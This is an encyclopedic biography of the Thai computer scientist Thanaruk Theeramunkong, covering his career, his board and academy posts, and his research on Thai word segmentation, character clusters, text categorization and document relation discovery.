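# Thanaruk Theeramunkong: Thai language processing researcher and former president of the Artificial Intelligence Association of Thailand

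## Who is Thanaruk Theeramunkong, and what posts has he held?

Thanaruk Theeramunkong (ธนารักษ์ ธีระมั่นคง) is a Thai computer scientist who works on natural language processing (using computers to analyse or produce human language) and data mining (finding patterns in large collections of data). He trained in Japan and is based at the Sirindhorn International Institute of Technology (SIIT), an English-language engineering institute within Thammasat University in Thailand. By September 2018 he was a professor there, president of the Artificial Intelligence Association of Thailand (AIAT) and an Associate Fellow of the Royal Society of Thailand, the national academy. He seems to have later become a Fellow, the academy's higher rank, and he sat on the board of a Thai banking group for a time.

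### Education in Tokyo

Theeramunkong earned all three of his degrees at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. His lecture to the science faculty of Mahidol University in Bangkok, *AI is all around* (Theeramunkong, 2019), lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering in 1990, a master's in 1992 and a doctorate in 1995, with a scholarship from the Japanese government. The slides give computer engineering as the field of both graduate degrees, while TISCO's undated company profile, *Prof. Dr. Thanaruk Theeramunkong*, gives computer science. The difference may come from translation, and his own slides are probably the better guide. Neither document names his doctoral thesis or supervisor.

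Language computing in Thailand was only getting started while he was away. In slides for a talk, Theeramunkong (2018) drew on a published history of the field by Asanee Kawtrakul and Prasong Praneetpolgrang. It dates the first national research project, on machine translation, to 1988–1991 and the first AI laboratory to 1992. The first laboratory for natural language processing, at Kasetsart University, followed in 1994, about a year before he finished his doctorate.

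### Learning a grammar from brackets

In 1996 and 1997 he published papers with Manabu Okumura on how a computer might learn a grammar from a bracketed corpus. A corpus is a collection of texts or recordings, often annotated, that researchers use to train and test language systems. A grammar here is a list of rules such as "a sentence can consist of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase". Learning the rules from a corpus is the alternative to having linguists write them by hand, which is slow and leaves out many sentences that occur in real text.

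In a bracketed corpus, somebody has marked where each phrase begins and ends:

[[the dog] [chased [a cat]]]

The brackets show that "a cat" is a unit and "chased a" is not. They have no labels to show that "the dog" and "a cat" are the same kind of unit, so they still need to be sorted into kinds.

That is where clustering comes in. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, a later work on how computers can learn syntax, describes the 1997 paper as combining distributional clustering with a bracketed corpus, along the lines of work by Pereira and Schabes in 1992. Distributional clustering rests on a simple idea: things that turn up in the same surroundings are probably things of the same kind. To apply it to brackets, a program can replace each word with its part of speech and then count what stands immediately to the left and right of each type of bracket. The percentages below are invented,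 to show the principle:

| What is inside the bracket | Between sentence start and a verb | Between a verb and sentence end | Between a noun and sentence end |
|---|---|---|---|
| determiner, noun ("the dog") | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| determiner, adjective, noun ("the old dog") | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| verb, determiner, noun ("chased a cat") | 0% | 5% | 95% |

One crude way to compare two rows is to add up the differences between them and halve the total. By this measure, the first two rows differ by 5 points and the first and third by 90, so the program groups the first two types as X and leaves the third as Y. These groups are something like the noun phrase and the verb phrase, though nobody gave the program those categories. When the program stops merging matters, because stopping too early leaves the grammar with a dozen names for the noun phrase, and stopping too late puts noun phrases and verb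 phrases in the same group.

Once every bracket has a label, the corpus gives the rules directly. The example sentence yields "X can be a determiner and a noun", "Y can be a verb and an X" and "a sentence can be an X and a Y". Counting then gives each rule a probability. If the corpus has 1,000 X brackets and 600 of them contain just a determiner and a noun, that rule gets 0.6. Most long sentences have many possible analyses. To choose one, a parser, the program that applies the grammar, can multiply the probabilities of the rules in each analysis and keep the analysis with the highest product.

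Researchers usually test a grammar of this sort by holding back some bracketed sentences, parsing them with the learned rules and comparing the result with the human brackets. In the sentence above, the annotator marked four units, counting the whole sentence. If the parser also produces four, but has "chased a" where the annotator has "a cat", then three of its four brackets are right (a precision of 75%), and it has found three of the annotator's four (a recall of 75%).

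How well a grammar-learning algorithm performs depends a lot on the corpus used to test it. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* notes that two such algorithms do reasonably well on ATIS, a very small and repetitive corpus with a limited vocabulary, but apparently less well on more realistic data.

The same work describes a 1995 attempt to cluster sequences of word classes by their contexts, which produced some linguistically plausible groups and many implausible ones. It also cites a 2001 estimate that another system would need 50 million sentences to learn a grammar of English. Brackets make the problem smaller because only genuine phrases are clustered. However, a person has to mark those phrases, so a method like this learns the names of the units but not their boundaries, which are arguably harder to learn. It also looks only at nearby context, a trait that *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*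 attributes to all the distributional techniques it reviews.

He continued to work on the subject and to collaborate with Okumura. His entry in dblp, an online computer science bibliography, lists joint papers with Okumura from 2008 and 2009, including one on extracting Thai–English term translations from medical websites. It also lists a 2019 paper, written with four other co-authors, on building a Thai treebank, which is a corpus with the phrase structure of each sentence marked. That paper came 22 years after the second grammar paper and dealt with the kind of data that such methods need.

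### At SIIT

It is unclear when he joined SIIT. The introductions in his 2018 and 2019 slides and the company profile give neither the year nor the dates of his promotions. The earliest dated evidence of him in Thai academic life is a survey of the country's AI research that he and Boonserm Kijsirikul published in 1999, so he was in the Thai research community within four years of his doctorate, though not necessarily at SIIT. In the version of the survey he still showed audiences two decades later, speech recognition was the most popular area, followed by natural language processing.

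Theeramunkong was using the title of professor by 25 September 2018, when he spoke at the annual conference of Thailand's National Electronics and Computer Technology Center. He used it again in a talk at Mahidol in October 2019. It is unclear how long before the 2018 talk he received it. TISCO also lists an administrative post, programme director for information and communication technology for embedded systems (the small computers built into cars, appliances and machines), but gives no dates.

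The dblp bibliography gives SIIT as his affiliation but does not say as of when. The latest paper it lists for him is from 2025, on adapting an image-and-text model to classify sentiment. This does not establish what post he holds now, because a professor's name can keep appearing on papers after retirement.

He appears to have supervised at least nine students who had completed doctorates by October 2019, and perhaps fourteen. The 2019 slides list two totals for graduated students, 14 and 9, and label both "doctoral". One presumably refers to master's students, but the slide doesn't show which.

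On the same slide, Theeramunkong counted 48 papers in international journals, one book in English and five translated books. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 37 journal items up to the end of 2019, a few of them forewords to special issues. His count may still be right, since dblp can easily miss journals in neighbouring fields and he may have included papers that were accepted but not yet in print. But the gap is large enough that the figure of 48 is best treated as his own tally.

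### The Royal Society and the research bodies

The Royal Society of Thailand has two main ranks, plus honorary fellows. The society itself appoints Associate Fellows (*phakhi samachik*). Fellows (*ratchabandit*) come from among the Associate Fellows and are appointed by royal command. For example, the society's official member page *ผู้ช่วยศาสตราจารย์จิรพัฒน์ ประพันธ์วิทยา* records the day in September 2017 on which a scholar of classical languages received his royal appointment as Fellow.

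No such date has been found for Theeramunkong. He was an Associate Fellow in the society's Academy of Science in September 2018, and he still described himself that way on 21 October 2019. TISCO lists that rank under his past experience and describes him as a current "Royal Graduate" of the same academy. This is almost certainly a literal translation of *ratchabandit*, meaning Fellow, though English-speaking readers could mistake it for a degree. If his 2019 slides were up to date, he was promoted after October 2019.

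The profile also lists him as a Senior Research Scholar of the Thailand Research Fund, an award for established researchers. It lists the fund together with its successor agency, Thailand Science Research and Innovation, and gives no year for the award.

He has had at least two roles at the National Research Council of Thailand, which drew up the country's AI research roadmaps in the early 2000s. TISCO lists him as a current "Director and Academic Committee of Industrial Unit" and, at some point in the previous five years, as a member of the council for information technology and communication arts. The English is awkward, and it is unclear how much authority either position carried. Other entries place him on a computer procurement committee at the Ministry of Interior and connect him with AI and the "internet of things" at the National Science and Technology Development Agency, but don't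 describe his work there. These entries are also undated.

His conference work is better documented. According to the profile, he sits on the steering committees of four international conference series, including the Pacific Rim International Conference on Artificial Intelligence (PRICAI) and the Pacific-Asia Conference on Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining (PAKDD). The profile does not give the dates he joined, but his involvement goes back to at least 2009. dblp lists him as an editor of the 2009 PAKDD proceedings from Bangkok, the 2016 PRICAI workshop papers from Phuket, and the main 2021 PRICAI proceedings from Hanoi. He also co-edited two volumes from a third series on the list, which covers software that supports knowledge work and creativity, after its meetings in Chiang Mai in 2010 and Phuket in 2015.

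### The TISCO directorship

The post furthest from his research was at TISCO, which began in 1969 as Thailand's first investment bank and is now a holding company with a commercial bank at its core. TISCO's profile of him lists him as an independent director of both the holding company and the bank, and as a member of the Risk Oversight Committee, which checks that the group follows its own risk policies and limits. Under the group's rules, an independent director may hold no more than 0.5% of the voting shares and may not have business ties that could sway his judgement.

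TISCO does not explain why it wanted him. One likely reason is that it uses a table of skills to help choose directors, and "IT & Digital Business" is one of the columns. At the start of 2024, six of the thirteen directors had a tick in that column.

Thanaruk was not on the board of TISCO's holding company or its bank as of 1 January 2024, according to TISCO's 2023 annual report. He was also not a candidate for the holding company's board at the 2023 annual meeting. This is stronger evidence that he was not a director than it would be at most companies, because TISCO's whole board stands for election every year. All the candidates were sitting directors seeking another term.

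So he served either before the 2023 meeting or after January 2024. An image on the profile page is labelled 1650966631556. Such labels are often timestamps in milliseconds, and if this one is, it corresponds to 26 April 2022. That would fit a directorship that began by the spring of 2022 and ended by the 2023 meeting, but the evidence is weak because a file's name can be older than the page. The profile's phrase "Current Position" does not prove that he still holds the seat.

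## How did he make computers find words in Thai text?

A program that learns grammar from brackets has to know what the words are. In English, spaces mark most of them, but Thai has no spaces between words. A well-known example of the resulting ambiguity is the string ตากลม, which can be divided as ตา|กลม, "round eyes", or ตาก|ลม, "exposed to the wind". Both are correct Thai, and a reader can tell which one the writer meant only from the rest of the sentence. Software for searching or translating Thai has traditionally started by making such choices, a step called word segmentation.

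### Dictionary methods and the words they miss

The first programs found words by looking them up in a dictionary. *AttaCut* (2019), by Pattarawat Chormai, Ponrawee Prasertsom and Attapol Rutherford, credits the first dictionary method to Poowarawan, who published it in 1986. The method, which became known as longest matching, reads from left to right, takes the longest dictionary word it can find at each point, and backs up only if it can't find a next word.

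Choosing the longest matching word easily leads to errors. ไปหามเหสี means "go to see the queen", and the correct segmentation is ไป|หา|มเหสี (go, see, queen). After ไป, however, the program chooses หาม ("carry") over หา ("see") because it is longer. The remaining letters happen to form เห ("deviate") and สี ("colour"), so the program never has to back up, and it produces "go carry deviate colour".

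Maximal matching, which Virach Sornlertlamvanich proposed in the 1990s, fixes this case. The program finds every way of dividing the sentence into dictionary words and keeps the one with the fewest words. Here it chooses the reading with "queen", which has three words, over the other, which has four. But both readings of ตากลม have two words, and the usual tie-breaker is to prefer the longer first word. That always gives "exposed to the wind", even when the sentence is about somebody's eyes.

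Both methods also need the right words in the dictionary. If มเหสี is missing, maximal matching produces "go carry deviate colour" too, and nothing in the output shows the mistake. The missing word also affects the word before it, หา, which is misread as part of หาม.

To measure the damage, Theeramunkong and Usanavasin (2001), in *Non-Dictionary-Based Thai Word Segmentation Using Decision Trees*, built a dictionary from a corpus that people had already segmented, deleted words from it at random and ran both methods. These are some of the accuracies they found:

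| Unknown words | Maximal matching | Longest matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.24% | 97.03% |
| 15% | 89.99% | 87.97% |
| 20% | 86.21% | 82.60% |
| 30% | 68.07% | 64.52% |
| 50% | 54.01% | 48.67% |

The top row is a best case, because no real dictionary has every word in the text. Random deletion is also a crude approximation, because the words missing from real dictionaries are mostly names, technical terms and new words. But the drop is steep enough that the exact figures hardly matter.

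### Character clusters

Theeramunkong's best-known method starts with units smaller than a word. In 2000, he, Sornlertlamvanich, Thanasan Tanhermhong and Wirat Chinnan published a paper on searching Thai text using the Thai character cluster, a group of adjacent characters that cannot be separated under spelling rules.

Thai spelling makes such groups easy to find. A vowel sign goes before, after, above or below its consonant, and neither vowel signs nor tone marks can stand alone. So a front vowel such as เ or ไ must go with the consonant after it. An upper vowel, lower vowel or tone mark must go with the consonant it is written above or below. A rear vowel such as า or ะ must go with what comes before it. The 2001 system had 42 rules like these. A program can apply them knowing only each character's type, so it needs no dictionary.

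Here is how the rules divide ประเทศไทย, "Thailand":

| Cluster | Reason |
|---|---|
| ป | a consonant with nothing attached |
| ระ | the rear vowel ะ needs the consonant before it |
| เท | the front vowel เ needs the consonant after it |
| ศ | a consonant with nothing attached |
| ไท | the front vowel ไ needs the consonant after it |
| ย | a consonant with nothing attached |

Theeramunkong and Usanavasin give this division. The nine characters have eight gaps between them, and each gap might or might not be a word boundary, so there are 256 possible segmentations. The clusters rule out a boundary at three of the gaps, which leaves 32 segmentations, including the correct one, ประเทศ|ไทย ("country" and "Thai").

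Clusters are smaller than syllables here. ประ is one syllable in speech, but the rules leave ป on its own because a bare consonant could also be the end of the previous word. The rules also don't settle how to split ตากลม. They join า to ต, but ก could still belong with the letters before or after it.

The method is meant to ensure that a cluster never straddles two words, so a program that cuts only between clusters can't wrongly cut inside one. Theeramunkong and Usanavasin put the accuracy of this step at 100%, which is very nearly right. Sirichotedumrong, Na-Thalang and colleagues (2026), in *khammoon*, compared clusters with the boundaries that trained annotators had marked in Thai text and found that 11 of 142,025 boundaries fell inside a cluster. This was a harder test than the original because the annotators were marking units smaller than words.

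A search engine that indexes words can miss relevant pages if the text is segmented wrongly. If it matches raw characters instead, a search for รา ("mould") also returns every page containing เรา ("we"). Matching whole clusters avoids this false match, because เรา is a single cluster, and still needs no dictionary. However, a search for ลม ("wind") would still find กลม ("round").

A later experiment supports the general idea of searching Thai without a dictionary. In 2006, *Blind Evaluation for Thai Search Engines*, by Tongchim, Srichaivattana and colleagues including Sornlertlamvanich, compared a dictionary-free engine with ordinary word indexing on 83,453 newspaper web pages. Judges rated the first five results from each without knowing which engine had produced them, and the dictionary-free engine did better. That engine used a probabilistic method, though, so the experiment supports clusters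 only indirectly.

### From clusters to words with decision trees

Clusters are far too small to be words, so Theeramunkong and Usanavasin's 2001 system determined whether to join each pair of neighbouring clusters.

The program described each cluster by eight attributes. Six covered its vowels and consonants, such as whether it had a front vowel or what sound its final consonant made. The other two were its length and whether it contained a space or line break. For each pair of clusters, the program also used the cluster on either side, so each decision drew on four clusters and 32 attributes.

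The training examples came from text that people had segmented. In the sequence of clusters ระ, เท, ศ and ไท, the middle two belong to the same word, ประเทศ, so the correct answer is "combine". In the next sequence, เท, ศ, ไท and ย, the middle two belong to different words, so the answer is "do not combine". A program called C4.5 built a decision tree from thousands of such cases. The tree is a branching series of questions about the attributes that ends in an answer.

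Each answer also has a degree of certainty. If ten training examples ended up at the same point in the tree and six of them were "combine", the answer there is "combine" with a certainty of 60%. The researchers could choose how certain the tree had to be before the program joined two clusters. To test the system, they divided the corpus into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four (five-fold cross-validation).

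| Certainty needed to join | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| never join (clusters alone) | 52.12% | 44.93% |
| 100% | 63.72% | 62.97% |
| 70% | 91.92% | 87.41% |
| 50% | 94.52% | 85.51% |

Precision here is measured on word boundaries instead of brackets, and accuracy is the share of the true words that the program got exactly. The first row is better than one might expect because many common Thai words, such as และ ("and"), are single clusters. When the program joins clusters only if it is completely certain, it leaves too many words in pieces. At 50% certainty, it joins more freely and starts to remove boundaries it should have kept. The best setting was about 70%, where the program still found 96.13% of the true boundaries.

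Theeramunkong and Usanavasin compared the tree's 87.41% with the results of the two dictionary methods when 20% of the words were unknown, and the tree beat both. At 15%, both dictionary methods were ahead, and with a complete dictionary they led by almost ten points. The tree was therefore the better choice only for text with many unfamiliar words, or where no decent dictionary existed. The researchers seem to have recognised this, since they planned to keep the dictionary and use the tree on the stretches of text the dictionary couldn't handle.

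A year earlier, Sornlertlamvanich, Potipiti and Charoenporn had used the same program to pick out words from a corpus, in *Automatic Corpus-Based Thai Word Extraction with the C4.5 Learning Algorithm*. Theeramunkong returned to decision trees in a 2004 journal paper with Tanhermhong, which appears in a publication list from NECTEC, Thailand's National Electronics and Computer Technology Center. The paper compared two kinds of features that a tree can use. Pattern-based features describe how a piece of text is written, much as the 32 attributes do. Statistical features measure how strings occur across a corpus, such as how often one follows another.

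### Unknown words and names

Theeramunkong then turned to the unknown words themselves. He worked with Jakkrit TeCho and Cholwich Nattee on a large collection of Thai medical text, where technical terms are a constant problem for dictionaries.

Suppose again that มเหสี ("queen") is missing from the dictionary, and that a program has flagged the stretch หา|ม|เห|สี as suspicious. The four clusters can form ten different runs, from a single cluster up to all four, and only one of these candidates is the unknown word. A classifier that looks at each candidate separately can therefore be right 90% of the time by rejecting all ten, but it would never find the word.

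TeCho, Nattee and Theeramunkong (2009), in *A Corpus-Based Approach for Automatic Thai Unknown Word Recognition using Ensemble Learning*, avoided this problem by grouping all the candidates from one place in the text. The program ranks the candidates in each group and picks the top one. If มเหสี scores 0.3 and no rival scores more than 0.2, the program picks it, even though a yes-or-no classifier would have rejected it.

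They combined this with boosting, a technique that trains several models in sequence, giving more weight in each round to the cases that earlier models got wrong, and then combines the models' votes. Here, a candidate's weight in the next round depended on its rank in its group and whether it was the right answer.

In the fuller journal version, *A Corpus-Based Approach for Automatic Thai Unknown Word Recognition Using Boosting Techniques* (2009), TeCho, Nattee and Theeramunkong reported that the top candidate was correct 90.93% of the time. They gave this as an improvement of 8.45% over naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature as independent evidence, and 6.79% over their own method without boosting. Using only the best features raised the figure to 93.93%. The right word was in the top ten 97.26% of the time (the earlier conference paper has 97.90%, so one of the two may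 be a misprint). The top-ten figure is less impressive if the groups are small. In the queen example, which has ten candidates, it would automatically be 100%.

In 2010 the same three researchers tried different penalties for bad rankings. Their method reached 89.24%, which was 5.25% better than penalising every bad ranking equally.

These percentages measure how often the program identifies an unknown word in a place where there might be one. The decision tree's 87.41% is a score for all the words in a text, so the figures aren't comparable.

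Names are another large source of unknown words. Programs usually segment the text first and look for names afterwards, so a name cut in the wrong place may never be found. Theeramunkong and Nattapong Tongtep tried doing both together in a paper for the volume Theeramunkong co-edited after the 2010 meeting in Chiang Mai. Their program groups characters into clusters, generates possible words and names from them, and ranks the possibilities with conditional random fields, statistical models that score a whole sequence of labels rather than each label separately. It scored 96.14% for words and 83.68% for names on the F-measure, which combines precision and recall.

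### What people still use

The clusters have stayed in use longer than the decision trees. Other researchers soon used them for tasks other than segmentation, and Sukhahuta and Luekhong (2011) applied them to braille in *Thai character cluster for braille printing characters translation*. Theeramunkong's laboratory at SIIT also offered others a clustering tool over the web, according to Language Grid's *Service Profile*.

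The clusters are probably most widely used in PyThaiNLP, a free software library that Wannaphong Phatthiyaphaibun started in 2016 as a high school student who wanted to build a Thai chatbot. Its default segmenter, NewMM, adds clusters to maximal matching, according to *PyThaiNLP* (Phatthiyaphaibun, Chaovavanich and colleagues, 2023), which cites the 2000 paper for the clusters. NewMM still looks words up in a dictionary, but it accepts a match only if the match ends at the edge of a cluster. The clusters therefore play a modest role, within the kind of dictionary method that Theeramunkong was trying to do without in the 2001 paper.

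NewMM is fast but not very accurate. On a standard benchmark it scored 71.18%, against 95.60% for the best system. Maximal matching scored 97% in a 2001 test, but that result isn't directly comparable because the test's dictionary came from the same corpus as the text. In speed tests by Sirichotedumrong and colleagues, NewMM processed 547,000 characters a second on one processor thread, compared with 44,500 for the neural segmenter AttaCut and 1,700 for another, DeepCut.

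Neural segmenters do much the same task by a different method. DeepCut, for example, learns from segmented text whether each character begins a new word, so nobody has to design 32 attributes by hand. It can also use the surrounding text to make a reasonable guess about a word that was not in its training text. Unfamiliar kinds of text are still a problem. In *Domain Adaptation of Thai Word Segmentation Models using Stacked Ensemble*, Limkonchotiwat, Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues (2020) start from the fact that Thai segmentation depends on the kind of text, and offer a way to adapt a trained model to a new kind.

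Some researchers have put clusters into neural models. Sornlertlamvanich and Yuenyong (2022) did so for recognising names, in *Thai Named Entity Recognition Using BiLSTM-CNN-CRF Enhanced by TCC*. Theeramunkong's old co-author Manabu Okumura has done similar work. In *Character-Based Thai Word Segmentation with Multiple Attentions*, Chay-intr, Kamigaito and Okumura (2023) argue that a single Thai character has no meaning of its own, while clusters, subwords and words carry more information.

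Khammoon, a small neural segmenter from November 2026, provides the clearest evidence that clusters still help. It divides text into morphemes, the smallest meaningful units, because Thai speakers often disagree about what counts as a word. For example, น้ำมัน ("oil") could reasonably be one word or two, and khammoon splits it into น้ำ ("water") and มัน ("fat").

Sirichotedumrong and colleagues cite the 2000 paper for a single restriction, that their program may never place a boundary inside a cluster. สินค้า ("goods") has six characters but only three clusters, so the neural network has two positions to decide. When the researchers removed this restriction, precision fell from 99.7% to 96.1% and recall barely moved. The program also produced 1,058 pieces that aren't valid Thai, such as ones beginning with a tone mark. The network had been trained on some 70 million characters but still hadn't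 fully learned the spelling rules, and a short list of rules from 2000 prevented these errors.

Better segmentation doesn't always improve results on later tasks. In the same study, small models trained to recognise names scored 0.727 with NewMM's words, 0.719 with khammoon's morphemes, 0.666 with DeepCut's words and 0.658 with AttaCut's. The researchers suggest that NewMM's boundaries may be closer to those in the test data.

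Large language models have made dividing Thai into words less important. They generally use subwords, pieces of text that an algorithm chooses because they occur often. These need not be words or mean anything, and models can take them directly from unsegmented Thai. But language models can still be unreliable at dividing Thai into words. When the khammoon researchers had a model with 30 billion parameters label their training text using their written guideline, it often left common compounds, such as ประเทศไทย, whole where the guideline required a cut.

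## What else has his research covered?

Word segmentation makes up only a small part of Theeramunkong's published work. As of 28 November 2025, dblp listed 49 journal items, 72 conference papers and 9 edited volumes under his name. Six of the journal items are forewords or introductions to special sections, and the other 43 are research papers. Twenty of those papers appeared in one journal from IEICE, a Japanese engineering society. He has also written an English-language textbook on data mining.

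The subjects range from reading handwritten Thai to predicting China's marriage rate. Theeramunkong is the first author of three of the 43 papers, the latest from 2005, and the last author of 32. In computing, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is often the supervisor, so much of what follows is probably the work of a group he led.

### Sorting documents into classes

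Theeramunkong worked with Verayuth Lertnattee for most of the 2000s on text categorization, the automatic sorting of documents into predefined classes. For example, web pages about medicines can be sorted into those on side effects and those on overdoses. Lertnattee is the first author of most of their papers.

Their classifiers compare a new page with a kind of average page for each class, called a centroid. To make a centroid, the program turns each training page in the class into a list of numbers, one for each word, then adds up the lists and scales the total to a standard length. A new page goes to the class whose centroid has the most similar proportions. This is fast because the program compares the page with a handful of centroids instead of thousands of training pages.

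The number for each word is its weight. The usual weight is tf × idf, where tf is how often the word occurs in the page and idf is higher for words that occur in few pages. In 2002, Theeramunkong and Lertnattee, in *Multi-Dimensional Text Classification*, added information about how each word is distributed:

weight = (tf × idf × icsd) / (tf_rms × sd)

Here sd is the standard deviation of the word's frequency across all pages, and icsd is the standard deviation of its average frequency across the classes. Suppose there are two pages on side effects and two on dosage. "Rash" occurs four times in each side-effects page and never in the dosage pages. "Tablet" occurs four times in one page of each class and never in the other two. Both words occur in half the pages, so they have the same idf, and both have an sd of 2. But the class averages for "rash" are 4 and 0, giving an icsd of 2, while those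 for "tablet" are 2 and 2, giving an icsd of 0. The formula therefore gives "tablet" a weight of zero.

The remaining term, tf_rms, is the root mean square of the word's frequency within a class. Dividing by it favours words that most pages in the class use about equally often over words that a few pages use heavily.

Theeramunkong and Lertnattee tested this formula, and a version without icsd, on two collections in which every page needed two labels. One had 4,199 pages from university computer science departments, which they sorted by type of page and by university. The other had 4,480 pages about drugs, sorted by topic and by type of drug. A program could choose from all the combinations at once (20 for the university pages and 35 for the drug pages) or choose each label separately. These are the shares of pages for which both labels were right:

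| Classifier | University, combined | University, separate | Drugs, combined | Drugs, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 57.32% | 57.37% | 60.04% | 61.85% |
| Naive Bayes | 62.66% | 69.66% | 69.61% | 79.51% |
| Centroid with icsd | 71.59% | 72.52% | 69.42% | 70.05% |
| Centroid without icsd | 63.42% | 69.90% | 73.28% | 77.99% |

The nearest-neighbours method gives a page the most common label among the training pages most like it. Choosing the labels separately worked better in every case, probably because it leaves more examples per class. The drug collection has 640 pages for each topic but an average of 128 for each combination.

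The evidence for the weighting itself is weaker. Including icsd improved results on the university pages but worsened them on the drug pages, where naive Bayes scored best. The table also has no centroid classifier with ordinary tf × idf, so it can't show how much the new weights added.

Buatoom, Kongprawechnon and Theeramunkong did make that comparison in *Document Clustering Using K-Means with Term Weighting as Similarity-Based Constraints* (2020), using five English collections and one of Thai opinions about reform. Weights of this type cut the centroid classifier's errors by 22.45% relative to tf × idf. If the ordinary version got 20 pages in 100 wrong, the new one would get 15 or 16 wrong. They reported a much larger cut of 58.96% for k-means, a method that groups documents without using known classes. That comparison is less fair because the new weights came from documents with known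 classes, information that ordinary k-means doesn't have.

Class size also complicates categorization, because a class with many training pages has a larger total before scaling. Lertnattee and Theeramunkong (2006), in *Class normalization in centroid-based text categorization*, combined an existing correction for class size with a new one based on how each word is spread within a class. The combination beat no correction by 30.09% and the existing correction alone by 4.29%, so most of the benefit came from the step that other researchers already used.

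Theeramunkong continued to work on weighting. In 2021, he, Chiraratanasopha and Boonbrahm adapted tf × idf to choose keywords for categories within larger categories, using opinions from public hearings. A category's own statistics were the most useful, followed by those of its sibling categories.

### Finding related papers and news stories

Shops use association rules, patterns of the form "where X occurs, Y tends to occur", to find products that customers buy together. *A Study on Document Relation Discovery Using Frequent Itemset Mining*, a doctoral thesis by Sriphaew that Theeramunkong supervised, applies the same approach to research papers. Its program treats each paper as a product and each word as a shopping basket holding the papers that contain it. Papers that appear together in many baskets are probably about related subjects.

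A small example from 2008 by Theeramunkong, Sriphaew and Okumura, in *Applying Latent Semantic Indexing in Frequent Itemset Mining for Document Relation Discovery*, has four papers and four words:

| | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Paper D | Largest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Word 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Word 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Word 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
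| Total | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 14 |

Support measures how much a group of papers has in common. The program takes each word's smallest count in the group, adds these up, and divides by the total of the largest counts, which is 14 here. For A and C, the smallest counts are 0, 4, 2 and 0, so the support is 6/14, or 43%. For A and B, it is 4/14, or 29%.

Confidence is the share of one paper's word occurrences that have a match in another paper, so it depends on the direction of the rule. All 6 word occurrences in C have a match in A, so the rule "C, therefore A" has a confidence of 100%. Only 6 of the 10 in A have a match in C, so "A, therefore C" has a confidence of 60%.

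The researchers' collection had 10,817 papers, which can form about 58 million pairs and 211 billion groups of three. Support also makes this search manageable, because a group can never have more support than a smaller group inside it. If a pair of papers falls below the minimum, the program can skip every larger group that contains both.

The groups are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of all the papers that are truly related. In *Quality Evaluation for Document Relation Discovery using Citation Information* (2007), Sriphaew and Theeramunkong used citations as a substitute for such a list. They removed the reference lists from the papers, used the program to find groups from the remaining text, and checked whether papers in the same group cited each other.

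Their main score, soft validity, is the share of the other papers in a group that the best-connected paper cites or is cited by. A group of three papers with only one citation between them scores 50%. A stricter version, hard validity, gives that group zero because no paper has a citation link to both of the others.

Pairs of adjacent words worked far better than single words. Among the 1,000 groups with the most support, soft validity was 45.47% with word pairs and 3.88% with single words. Random groups would have scored about 0.07%. Scores fell as lower-ranked groups were included, as expected if support is a good guide, and word pairs scored 19.51% across the top 100,000.

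Sriphaew and Theeramunkong also counted indirect citations, where one paper cites a second that cites a third. With chains of up to three citations, the top 1,000 groups from word pairs scored 98.47%. However, the average paper was linked this way to about 1,000 others, so even random groups would have scored almost 10%. The result for direct citations is more impressive because it was 676 times the chance level.

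Citations miss some relationships because authors don't cite everything relevant. Four experts with doctorates therefore rated a sample of groups as unrelated (0%), somewhat related (50%) or related (100%). In the sample from the top 1,000, groups found using word pairs averaged 77.08%, compared with 21.25% for those found using single words. That sample had only ten groups for each method, but the methods ranked in the same order in larger samples from further down the list.

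The 2008 paper used latent semantic indexing to look for papers that discuss the same subject in different words. This method compresses word counts so that words with similar patterns of use are treated as similar. With raw word counts, direct-citation validity rose from 14.29% to between 41% and 47% in the top 1,000, depending on the setting, but fell from 37.59% to at most 26.55% in the top 5,000.

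Nichnan Kittiphattanabawon then led work on linking news stories from different sources. *News Relation Discovery Based on Association Rule Mining with Combining Factors* (Kittiphattanabawon, Theeramunkong and Nantajeewarawat, 2011) compared 24 combinations of settings with human judgments. Word pairs with tf × idf and confidence were best at ranking related stories near the top, with a ranking mismatch of 0.41% in the top 50. Single words with a different measure, lift, were best at ranking unrelated stories at the bottom. The best combination therefore depends on whether the goal is to suggest a few good links or filter out bad ones.

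### Working with Thai texts

News and research papers are easier to analyse when names and parts of speech are marked, but marking them by hand is slow. In a 2013 paper, Nattapong Tongtep and Theeramunkong tried to automate most of this work for Thai. According to the abstract, published by IEICE, a dictionary gave a single label to 64.92% of the words and several possible labels to 10.94%, leaving 24.14% unknown. Patterns then cut the unknown words to 13.34%, and statistics cut the ambiguous ones to 3.01%. A person would still have to label about one word in six, and some of the single labels may be wrong.

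A year earlier, the same two researchers had looked for relations between verbs and the people and places in crime news. Thai had no practical parser, so their program relied on simple clues such as spaces, the type of name and the number of names nearby. Using 1,736 pairs, it scored between 93.50% and 99.19% on the F-measure for four types of relation. These scores are high, but crime reports are fairly formulaic and other kinds of text could be harder.

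Summaries raise another problem, because Thai doesn't mark where sentences end. A program that builds a summary from whole sentences must first identify the sentences. Nongnuch Ketui led work that instead used elementary discourse units, which are roughly clauses. She, Theeramunkong and Chutamanee Onsuwan published rules for finding these units in 2012, and in 2015 they described a system for summarizing several Thai documents.

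Another paper by Ketui and Theeramunkong, from 2016, covers dividing the documents into units, connecting the units in a graph and selecting some of them. In such graph methods, a unit that resembles many others is usually a good candidate because several articles are reporting the same thing, but the program also has to avoid choosing two units that repeat each other. Theeramunkong returned to summarization in 2024, co-writing a paper on Burmese with lead author Hlaing Myat Nwe.

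### Emotional and impaired speech

Sawit Kasuriya led the development of EMOLA, a corpus of emotional Thai speech from *lakorn*, or television drama. He, Theeramunkong and two other researchers described it in a 2019 journal paper, which followed a 2013 conference paper on an earlier stage of the project. Television drama contains plenty of anger and grief, which are hard to record in ordinary life. But actors may express emotions more strongly than other people do, so a system trained on their speech could miss milder cases.

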